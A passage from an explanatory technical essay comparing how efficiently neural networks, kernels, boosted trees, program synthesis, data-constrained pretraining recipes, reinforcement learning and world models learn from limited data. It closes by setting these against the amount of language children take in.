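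The guesses may also improve the models less than they appear to. Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the gains came from better formatting of answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search with 300 guesses per noise level and checks the best 20 on new GSM8K problems. Some guesses still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of those selected did. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights unchanged and added random shifts to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. The benefit may therefore come mainly from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. Either way, success at this stage is poor evidence that guessing could replace the original training.

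### Guess and check

In 2023, in experiments that Wilson cites, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew complete sets of random weights until one set classified every training image correctly. They also tried a search that made trial changes to the weights and kept those that lowered the loss. With small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD.

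This is good evidence that much of the bias towards useful solutions comes from how weights map to functions. But the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of examples. If a random network had an even chance of labelling each of $n$ two-class examples correctly, it would take about $2^n$ draws to fit them all, which is 65,536 for 16 examples and about $10^{15}$ for 50. The bias towards simple functions improves the odds for real images, but nobody could fit the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 this way.

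Besides being fast, gradient descent may help networks generalise. In 2024, Peleg and Hein compared random networks that fitted a small training set with networks trained by SGD on the same data. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under random sampling. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline.

Theory can go where the experiments can't. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider data that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain, and a learner that draws at random from all the networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit the data. A large network can contain a copy of the small one. The weights leading into the copy have to stay close to particular values, with those from spare units close to zero so that they don't disturb it. That fixes about $wW$ weights in each layer. The other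 weights, about $W^2$ per layer, can take almost any value. Networks that contain the right answer therefore take up a surprisingly large share of the weight space, and the error on new cases shrinks at a rate of

$$\frac{wd\,WD}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra factor of $d$ is there because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters. A similar guarantee holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

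Madhow and Wang call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule and point out that nobody could feasibly run it. Together with Chiang's experiments, their proof suggests that gradient descent is less the source of generalisation than a practical way to reach solutions that generalise, even if Peleg and Hein are right that it adds some useful bias.

### Networks that can't learn features

Another experiment keeps the network's architecture but prevents it from learning new features. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the output is approximately

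$$f(x,\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \Delta\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$$

The derivatives on the right depend only on the input and the starting weights, so they don't change during training. They act as a fixed list of features, one for each weight, and training only adjusts how much each feature contributes.

The two-weight network $y = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ shows where this goes wrong. At $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, with an input of 2, the output is 1 and its derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 2 and 1. According to the approximation, the smallest change that raises the output to 3 adds 0.8 to $w_1$ and 0.4 to $w_2$. The real network then outputs 3.64, because the approximation ignores the product of the two changes.

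In a very wide network, so many weights share the correction that each one barely moves, and the products become negligible. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. The trained network is then a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. It measures similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which compares the derivatives for the new input with those for each training example.

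A 2021 forum post, *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argues that real networks are close to this limit, and that training therefore picks a solution from a set of functions that the random starting weights have already determined. A commenter on the post objects that kernels generally do a bit worse than the original networks, even on fairly easy problems, and can't explain feature learning.

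Kernels compare best with neural networks when data are scarce. In 2020, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues trained both on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a standard 34-layer network. In 2019, Arora's group had found that such a kernel scored 77% with the full training set, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation and similar refinements. Later improvements brought kernels to about 89%, but the best ordinary networks had already passed 95%.

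Computing an exact kernel also requires comparing every pair of training examples, which means 1.25 billion pairs for CIFAR-10 and about 800 billion for ImageNet. And a kernel with fixed features learns none that it could carry over to another task. Yang and Hu pointed out in 2021 that the tangent-kernel limit therefore misses the feature learning that makes pretraining useful, and they described a different scaling under which even infinitely wide networks learn features.

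Removing feature learning thus reduces performance only a little on small datasets, but a lot on the large ones where networks are most successful. This agrees with the theory of sparse parity, where learners with fixed features are also at a heavy disadvantage.

### Tables of data

For years, boosted trees usually outperformed neural networks on tables of data, such as hospital records or lists of house sales. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

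In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree-based methods with several kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. They tried random settings for each method and compared the methods after equal numbers of trials. The tree-based methods performed better on average, regardless of the number of trials.

The team then changed the data to find out why. Adding columns of random numbers hurt simple networks more than trees. Smoothing the relationship between inputs and answers hurt trees more, which suggests that networks have trouble with jagged relationships. The team also rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of all the columns, and networks then overtook trees. A column such as age or income usually means something by itself, and a tree splits the data on one column at a time. A simple network initially treats single columns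 and mixtures of them alike, so it has to learn from the data which of them matter.

In 2025, however, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature*, a transformer that beat boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after 4 hours of tuning. Its designers pretrained it on about 100 million artificial tables, which they generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. Given a new table, TabPFN reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters, which is in-context learning.

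TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues released the same year, covers 51 datasets chosen from over a thousand. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets. Boosted trees still did well, but ordinary networks had caught up with them when researchers allowed enough time to tune and combine several models.

TabPFN's success is compatible with the earlier result. Grinsztajn's networks had to learn how tables work from 10,000 rows, whereas TabPFN had already learned a prior that its designers built into its artificial training data. Some of the rules that generated those data were decision trees. The comparison shows that a network can learn a prior from millions of examples and then apply it to a new problem in seconds. Boosted trees have no comparable way to carry over what they learned from other tables.

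### Explicit programs

Program search replaces a network's parameters with readable code. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives an example from a study of mouse behaviour, in which a short learned program detects when one mouse is sniffing another by checking the distance between them and their accelerations. The program scored 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent network, but it had ready-made functions for picking out distance and acceleration.

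DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns its own building blocks for writing programs. It starts with a few basic operations and searches for programs that solve a set of problems. It then finds code that recurs in its solutions and adds it to a library as new functions. In one test, it worked from data generated by physics equations. Starting with general operations on lists and numbers, it built functions for vector addition and the dot product, then used them to write formulas. After eight rounds, it had found 93% of the 60 laws and identities in the test.

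DreamCoder needs very little data for each problem. Its list-processing tasks each came with 15 input-output examples, and a correct program also works on lists far longer than any in the examples. But searching for a program can take a lot of computation. If there are 30 choices for each symbol, there are $6 \times 10^{14}$ programs of 10 symbols. Searching all of them at a billion programs per second would take about a week, and searching all programs of 20 symbols would take about 11 trillion years.

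A library can make such programs feasible to find. If the 20-symbol program becomes a chain of 5 calls to a library of 60 functions, there are only about 800 million candidates. Ellis and colleagues report that DreamCoder took less than 10 minutes to find a program that sorts lists. The same program takes 32 function calls when written in the original operations, and they estimate that a brute-force search for it would have taken more than $10^{72}$ years.

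DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. But it could build the library only because some of the training problems were easy enough to solve without it. Like a network learning a staircase function, DreamCoder needs simpler problems that lead up to the hard ones, because without them it has to do the full search.

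Another advantage of networks is that small changes to their weights usually cause small changes in their output, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Changing one symbol in a program often breaks it completely, so a nearly correct program may score no better than a hopeless one. Chaudhuri names scalability as the main problem for methods that rely on symbolic search, and the most common remedy is to let a network guide the search. DreamCoder trains a network to guess which functions a new problem will need, so its results are better evidence of what programs add to networks than of what programs could do alone. More recent systems use large language models to write the candidate programs.

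### Hardware and tuning

All these comparisons favour the kind of learner that engineers have spent the most time improving. In 2020, Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large matrices, but much worse at following a different path through a decision tree for each input or running millions of unrelated small programs.

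Sarkar's work on ES shows how large this effect can be. In the standard method, every copy of the model has its own noisy weight matrix, so the chip fetches each weight from memory, uses it for one multiplication, and spends most of its time waiting. Sarkar and colleagues instead built the noise for each matrix out of two random vectors, $a$ and $b$. If the shared matrix is $M$ and the noise has size $\sigma$, a copy's output for the input $u$ is

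$$uM^{\top} + \sigma\,(u\cdot b)\,a^{\top}$$

The chip can compute the first part for all the copies together, and the second part takes little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Training models with a billion parameters became over a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of just running them. The learning principle didn't change, so judging ES by its earlier speed on a GPU would have greatly underrated it.

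Tuning is harder to correct for. Researchers chose today's activation functions, starting weights and normalisation layers largely because they work well with backpropagation, and the ES experiments mostly used networks designed this way. Far fewer people have worked on program search, and with much less computing power. But these advantages can't fully explain the success of networks, because they overtook hand-designed features and kernel methods in image recognition, where those methods had received most of the effort before 2012.

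Whether to correct for hardware depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone forecasting the next few years should count a good fit with existing chips as an advantage, but someone asking whether a much better learner is possible should not, because engineers could design different chips for that learner.

To compare the learners themselves, a test would have to count everything each one received before it saw the task, including TabPFN's artificial tables and DreamCoder's basic operations. It would have to measure data and arithmetic operations separately from hours on a particular chip, and give both learners the same amount of tuning, as Grinsztajn and colleagues did. It would also have to cover a wide range of dataset sizes, since Arora's fixed kernel beat the trained network with 640 photographs but lost to it with 50,000.

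## Experiments with limited data: how far compute can replace it

Barak's sparse-parity networks and Power's division network could both make up for missing examples with more training steps. Developers of language models would like to do the same, because text is getting scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples.

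### What the scaling law allows

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough limit on this exchange. In a compute-optimal model, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the penalty for limited size is $\beta/\alpha$ times the penalty for limited data. Together they come to $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can afford a data penalty as big as that whole sum and still reach the same loss. If $D'$ is the smaller dataset it needs, then

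$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5 under the exponents that Hoffmann's team published (0.34 and 0.28), or 7.1 under the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues.

Most of the reduction in data comes from the first tenfold increase in parameters. Under the corrected formula, a model with ten times the parameters needs 3.5 times less data and 2.9 times more training compute. A model with a hundred times the parameters needs 5.3 times less data, but 19 times more compute.

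The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a version of this calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the limit at about ten, estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

His limit is too low for most models in use because it assumes a compute-optimal starting point. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, ten times the compute-optimal amount for its size. Under the corrected formula, its size penalty is 0.08 and its data penalty is only 0.03, so an infinitely large model could match it with about 33 times less data. The factor is about 170 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but only 2.4 for Gopher, which was already too big for its data. The large factors mostly reflect how much extra text the small models needed to make up for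 their size. They narrow Patel's gap, but close it only if the true gap is at the very bottom of his range.

All these numbers also depend on using the formula where little evidence supports it, since an infinite model has zero tokens per parameter. Besiroglu's team left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, out of their main fit because the losses were strangely high. The formula also implies that cutting a dataset from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that this increase was larger for bigger models. A shortage of data therefore raises the loss of big models more than the formula predicts, which makes the limit look optimistic.

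It could also be pessimistic, because it describes one way of training. Hoffmann's models were trained in a single pass over their text, with ordinary settings, and a method designed for scarce data might follow a different curve.

### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on compute

Kim's team looked for such a recipe by fixing the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and asking how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

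They first tried the standard approach of making several passes, or epochs, through the data and using a bigger model. Both changes helped at first, but too many passes raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75.

Part of the trouble was a single setting. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. For the two largest models the best value was 3.2, about 30 times the usual. Once Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

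$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so the benefit of size arrives quickly and then runs out. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives 3.47, already close to the limit of 3.43.

Kim's team next trained several models separately, each with its own random starting weights and data ordering, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models, combined this way, beat the limit for a single model of any size. As an explanation, the team point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that the data contain several clues to the right answer, and that a single network tends to learn one of them, while networks with different starting points learn different ones. Large ensembles did better when each member was trained with more passes and less weight decay, even though this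 made each member overfit more and perform worse by itself.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with standard settings | 3.75 | trained |
| One 300M model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | trained |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| One 300M model distilled from eight | 3.36 | trained |
| Eight 300M models | 3.32 | trained |
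| Unlimited number of 300M models | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. This headline result comes from fitting one curve to the end points of other fitted curves. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

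Training the five models takes about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations if each makes 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule of thumb suggests. With unlimited text, the same compute would train a compute-optimal model of a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, a hundred times the data that the ensemble had. So compute can replace data here, but very inefficiently, and nobody would choose to do this while fresh text was still available.

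Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, since every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that extra compute. The team had the eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size. More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter teacher also produced a student better than itself, and that student roughly matched the 3.43 limit. The generated text added no new facts, so the teacher must not have learned everything it could from the original tokens.

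Kim's team also used their methods to further train Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. An ordinary run on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2%, and the team describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. Some of that reduction comes from tuning. Smaller batches alone raised a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the run on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings.

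### The Slowrun

For models trained from scratch, the largest claimed reduction in data comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a challenge to get the lowest loss from 100 million training tokens using any amount of compute. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in all, had matched the loss a standard model reaches with a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

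By June it was 12.9-fold. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) avoids training every member of the ensemble from scratch. The learning rate falls and then jumps back up every two passes through the data, and a copy of the model is saved each time the rate reaches its lowest point. The jump changes the weights enough that the next copy makes somewhat different mistakes. Each new copy also learns partly by imitating the previous copy's predictions. At the end, a short fit on held-out text sets how much each copy contributes to the combined prediction. The copies that contribute most are often mediocre alone but right where the others are wrong.

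Two such runs, with 256 passes in total, produced 128 copies and a loss of 3.003. Eight separately trained models with the same total number of passes got 3.048. Without the imitation step, the loss was 3.028, so that step accounted for more than half of the improvement over the separate models. Mandal and colleagues present the method as a practical one related to Solomonoff induction, because it averages many explanations of the data and uses performance on held-out text in place of program length.

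Reaching the 12.9-fold figure took 960 passes over the data, so the models processed 96 billion tokens to match what the baseline gets from about 1.3 billion. In the smaller version, the best results came from running all 128 copies for every prediction, although 16 did almost as well. Mandal's team suggested distilling the ensemble into one model but did not try it.

The Slowrun's factor is more than twice that of Kim's recipe, but the Slowrun isn't necessarily more than twice as good, because the two factors are measured against different baselines. Kim's baseline already repeats its data, with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned. Q Labs also designed the Slowrun challenge, chose its baseline and reported the result. Still, the losses were measured on held-out text, and the gains carried over to three simple benchmarks, where average accuracy rose from 64.4% for the eight separate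 models to 66.0%.

### How often text bears repeating

Repetition is the simplest way to spend compute on a fixed dataset. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues estimated what repeated text is worth in fresh text. If a dataset has $U$ tokens and the model makes $R$ extra passes after the first, its effective size is

$$U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

where $R^*$ is a constant that they put at about 15. After four passes, $R$ is 3 and the data are worth 3.7 times a single pass, nearly as much as four times the text. After 16 passes they are worth about 10.6 times, and no number of passes gets beyond about 16. The usual advice to stop at about four epochs comes from this work.

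The formula has a flaw that Kim's experiments exposed. It says that extra passes never hurt, and they do. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that overfitting got worse faster than in proportion to the number of passes. It was also worse for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as fresh ones and then adds a penalty

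$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

to the Chinchilla formula. Weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual, reduced $P$ by about 70%.

Lovelace and colleagues then used each law to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and trained the three resulting models. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as fresh, gives 700 million parameters and 10 passes. Muennighoff's law gives 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the most detailed version of the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The perplexities, which are the exponentials of the losses, were 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively. When text is limited, it is apparently better to train a large model on it for a few passes than a small model for many.

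It is also better to train one model on repeated data until it stops improving, and only then to train more models for an ensemble. In the Slowrun setting, one model that made four passes over the data reached a loss of 3.37, while an ensemble of four models that made one pass each reached only 3.69.

Another way to make repetition less harmful is to change the text slightly each time. Xu's team hid random tokens in the input while still training the model to predict the next token, so that it couldn't simply recall the passage. They also kept the ordinary training objective, so each batch needed two forward passes. Added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much data.

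### Making new text from old

A model can also write its own extra training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns how documents in the training set relate to one another and uses that to write new ones. First, a search finds pairs of similar documents. A model with the same architecture as the final one then learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Next, it writes a new companion for each of a random selection of documents from the training set. Finally, the final model trains on the original and new documents together.

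Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens. With equal training compute, it consistently beat repeating the original text, and it achieved a significant fraction of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The new documents typically kept the central idea of the original but developed it differently, rather than just paraphrasing the text. The model that wrote them learned only from the same training set, so the gain can't come from another model's knowledge.

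Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't have that advantage. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web documents as questions and answers, tables and other formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the rewritten documents worked better than repeating the originals for models below about 50 million parameters, but worse for models above about 190 million. The paraphrasing model had already learned from other text, so some of the small models' gains came from that extra data. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for rewriting.

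Language models can also begin training on data that have nothing to do with language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to the same local rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks with random weights as the rules, and trained language models to predict the resulting grids before training them on any text. To predict an unfamiliar grid, a model has to work out the rule from earlier steps, which may be useful practice for learning from a prompt.

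After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters did up to 6% better at language modelling and trained up to 1.6 times faster. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less, although it used more compute. If these results hold, the method saves both data and compute, since 164 million tokens is only about 2% of the compute-optimal training set for even the smallest of these models.

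That may not hold up in a fairer comparison. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares several synthetic datasets of this kind with repeating the text a model already has, and finds repetition more useful, even when text is scarce. The models gradually lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once they began training on language. The paper attributes this to the order of training, and leaves open the possibility that synthetic data might help at another stage.

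Apart from the automata, only one method in this group, choosing better settings, saves data without using more compute. Stronger weight decay, for example, adds no computation per step. Extra passes, ensembles, masked inputs and generated documents all save data by using more compute, in some cases much more.

### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim's team repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The estimated saving stayed above fivefold each time. The curves fitted to the results had nearly the same shape, so the team predicts that the saving would be the same factor at any scale. An eightfold range of data is weak evidence for that prediction, because frontier models train on at least ten thousand times as much.

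Qin's team reach a gloomier conclusion about repetition. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and let Muennighoff's $R^*$ vary with the size of the model and the dataset. They found that

$$R^* \propto \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}$$

The powers of $N$ almost cancel, so $R^*$ depends mainly on how much text there was to begin with and is roughly proportional to $D^{-0.42}$. By the fitted constants, endless repetition of 200 million tokens could add the equivalent of about 20 more such datasets, while repeating Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion endlessly would add only about 60%. Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs is the right number only for models of around 3 billion parameters with compute-optimal data, and that larger models should repeat less.

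This doesn't contradict Kim's constant factor, because Kim's baseline repeats its data while Qin's uses each text only once. A recipe could keep a constant advantage over tuned repetition even as both fell further behind training on fresh text.

But Qin's law is also an extrapolation, and an imprecise one. When the team fitted it to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. At the losses in Kim's experiments, an 8% error is as large as the whole difference between the tuned single model and the unlimited ensemble. One of Muennighoff's larger runs suggests that the law overstates the harm of repeating data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes through its data finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained only on fresh text, whereas Qin's constants imply a gap of roughly 2%.

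Yang's trillion-token experiment is the best evidence that some data savings persist as datasets grow, because it ran at a scale where repeating data should already help less. But it tested only one method, and the savings of fivefold or more in these experiments all come from datasets of 4 billion tokens or less. Developers with trillions of tokens can probably count on a modest multiple in data savings.

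### One bit per attempt

After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and an automatic check passes or fails the result. How little the model learns from each attempt is a bigger worry here than running out of tasks.

The amount of information in a result depends on how predictable it was. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

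$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% it is 0.011, because nearly every attempt fails and the model could have guessed that. Showing the model a correct answer that it would have produced once in a thousand tries gives $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much.

The model also gets only that single result for the whole attempt. If attempts are 10,000 tokens long and half of them pass, each result gives the model one bit, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, a model with Chinchilla's loss gets nearly 3 bits from each token it reads.

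The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million. The loss is greater for longer tasks, since a task that takes ten times as many tokens still gives only one pass-or-fail result. In a second essay, he compared published charts of model performance and concluded that an improvement achieved by using 100 times more compute to answer questions would take about 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. He therefore expected gains from scaling up this kind of training to become unaffordable fairly soon.

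Patel describes reinforcement learning as an expensive way to make data. The developer uses compute to generate attempts at a task, keeps the good ones, and trains the model to produce more like them. This only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, so developers first pay experts in each field to write examples. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Qiu compares with evolution strategies, generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

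There are good replies to the one-bit argument, at least as a forecast. Bits measure how surprising something is, not how useful it is. Most of the 3 bits in a token of web text concern word choice or names that won't come up again, while a pass or fail measures exactly what the developer wants to improve. And if pretraining has already given the model the necessary skills, selecting among them may take very little information, since choosing one approach out of a million takes only 20 bits.

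A 2025 experiment by John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines supports this. They froze a pretrained model and trained only a tiny set of added weights, and for reinforcement learning this worked as well as training the whole model. They expected this result because reinforcement learning provides only a few bits of information per attempt, which a small number of weights can store. The result also suggests that reinforcement learning is better at bringing out what a model already knows than at teaching it a new field, which is close to Patel's complaint.

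The limit also applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. A developer learns more from knowing that a program failed 3 of 20 tests than from knowing only that it failed, and a stronger model can grade every token of an attempt. But someone has to supply this richer feedback, and for a task that no model or person can yet do well, the final result may be the only feedback available.

### Learning from what happens as well as from the score

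A game-playing agent or a robot can learn much more from each attempt if it is trained to predict what it will see next, because even a moment with no reward shows how the world responded to an action. This learned predictor is called a world model. Once the agent has one, it can practise on the model's predictions without collecting more real experience.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns this way. Its world model compresses the screen into an internal description, then predicts the next description rather than the next picture, along with the reward and how well things will go from there. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. It also revisits old experience and plans again with its improved model, so it can learn from the same moment many times.

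The usual test gives an agent 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester who also practised for about two hours scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had a median score of about 1.3 and a mean of about 2.4. In 2021, the first EfficientZero had already roughly matched DQN, the method that made Atari a standard test, with 500 times less play.

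Despite those averages, the agent did very badly in some games. Games such as Breakout, where it scored more than ten times as much as the tester, raise the mean a lot. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent scored about 100 points and the tester scored nearly 70,000. In Seaquest, the agent scored about 2,000 and the tester scored 42,000. Rewards in Private Eye are far apart, and an agent that has never found one can't plan towards it. A person can read the screen, guess what a detective is supposed to do, and go looking.

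Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. The world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent learned to imitate the players, and then improved on them by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The researchers then put it in the real game, where it had to start with nothing and find a diamond, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

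The agent found a diamond in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts, and in 29% it made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needs before it can mine diamonds. That was the first time an agent had found diamonds without practising in the game, and it did better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from about 100 times as much video. With the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video, the world model learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions. It learned the rest from video without key presses.

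Dreamer 4 still depended on a lot of data, 2,500 hours of recordings of people who already knew how to play Minecraft, and its success rate was below 1%. Training a world model with 2 billion parameters and then practising inside it also took a lot of compute. For language models, replacing real attempts with a world model is often less worthwhile. In programming, running the real tests usually takes fewer resources than training a network to predict their results. A world model would save the most where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics.

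## Comparisons with children and the human brain

People seem to learn language from tens of thousands of times less data than language models do, which makes a tenfold saving look small. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over the waking hours of 18 years. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens gets 50,000 to 500,000 times as much data as the person.

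The psychologist Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. Children who hear a lot of speech get up to a million words a month, and children who hear little get about 100,000. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million in total. The last three columns of this table divide the size of a training set by each person's total:

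| Person | Words so far | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 3 (15 trillion) | A set of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 230,000 | 2.5 million | 17 million |
| 5-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 23,000 | 250,000 | 1.7 million |
| 20-year-old who heard little and doesn't read | 30 million | 47,000 | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| 18-year-old, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 7,000 | 75,000 | 500,000 |
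| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 3,500 | 38,000 | 250,000 |

English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so converting the person's words to tokens would lower all of these ratios by about a quarter.

These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners didn't end up with the same abilities. Llama 3 picked up some law, organic chemistry and Portuguese from its 15 trillion tokens, and very few 20-year-olds know all three. If Michaud's theory of skills is roughly right, most of a large training set goes toward things that rarely come up, so part of the gap is due to the model's breadth. Frank also warns that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but test models on hard ones. He still expects a gap on fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the tests given to language models.

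### Models that get a child's share of words

A fairer comparison gives a model about as many words as a child hears and tests what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main contests, one limiting the training text to 10 million words and the other to 100 million. The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia articles.

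Models learn a lot of grammar from this much text. One test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are lost" and "the keys to the cabinet is lost", and checks whether it finds the grammatical one more probable. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, report some of the best recent results. Their models pass each word through the same block of layers 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

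| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Which things have which properties (COMPS) | 50 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| Everyday knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Which objects are in which box (entity tracking) | 20 | 24.5 | 32.7 |

Warstadt and colleagues, who introduced BLiMP in 2020, found that individual people agreed with its answers about 89% of the time. So the grammar score at 100 million words is most of the way from chance to human performance, but the scores for world knowledge are barely above chance.

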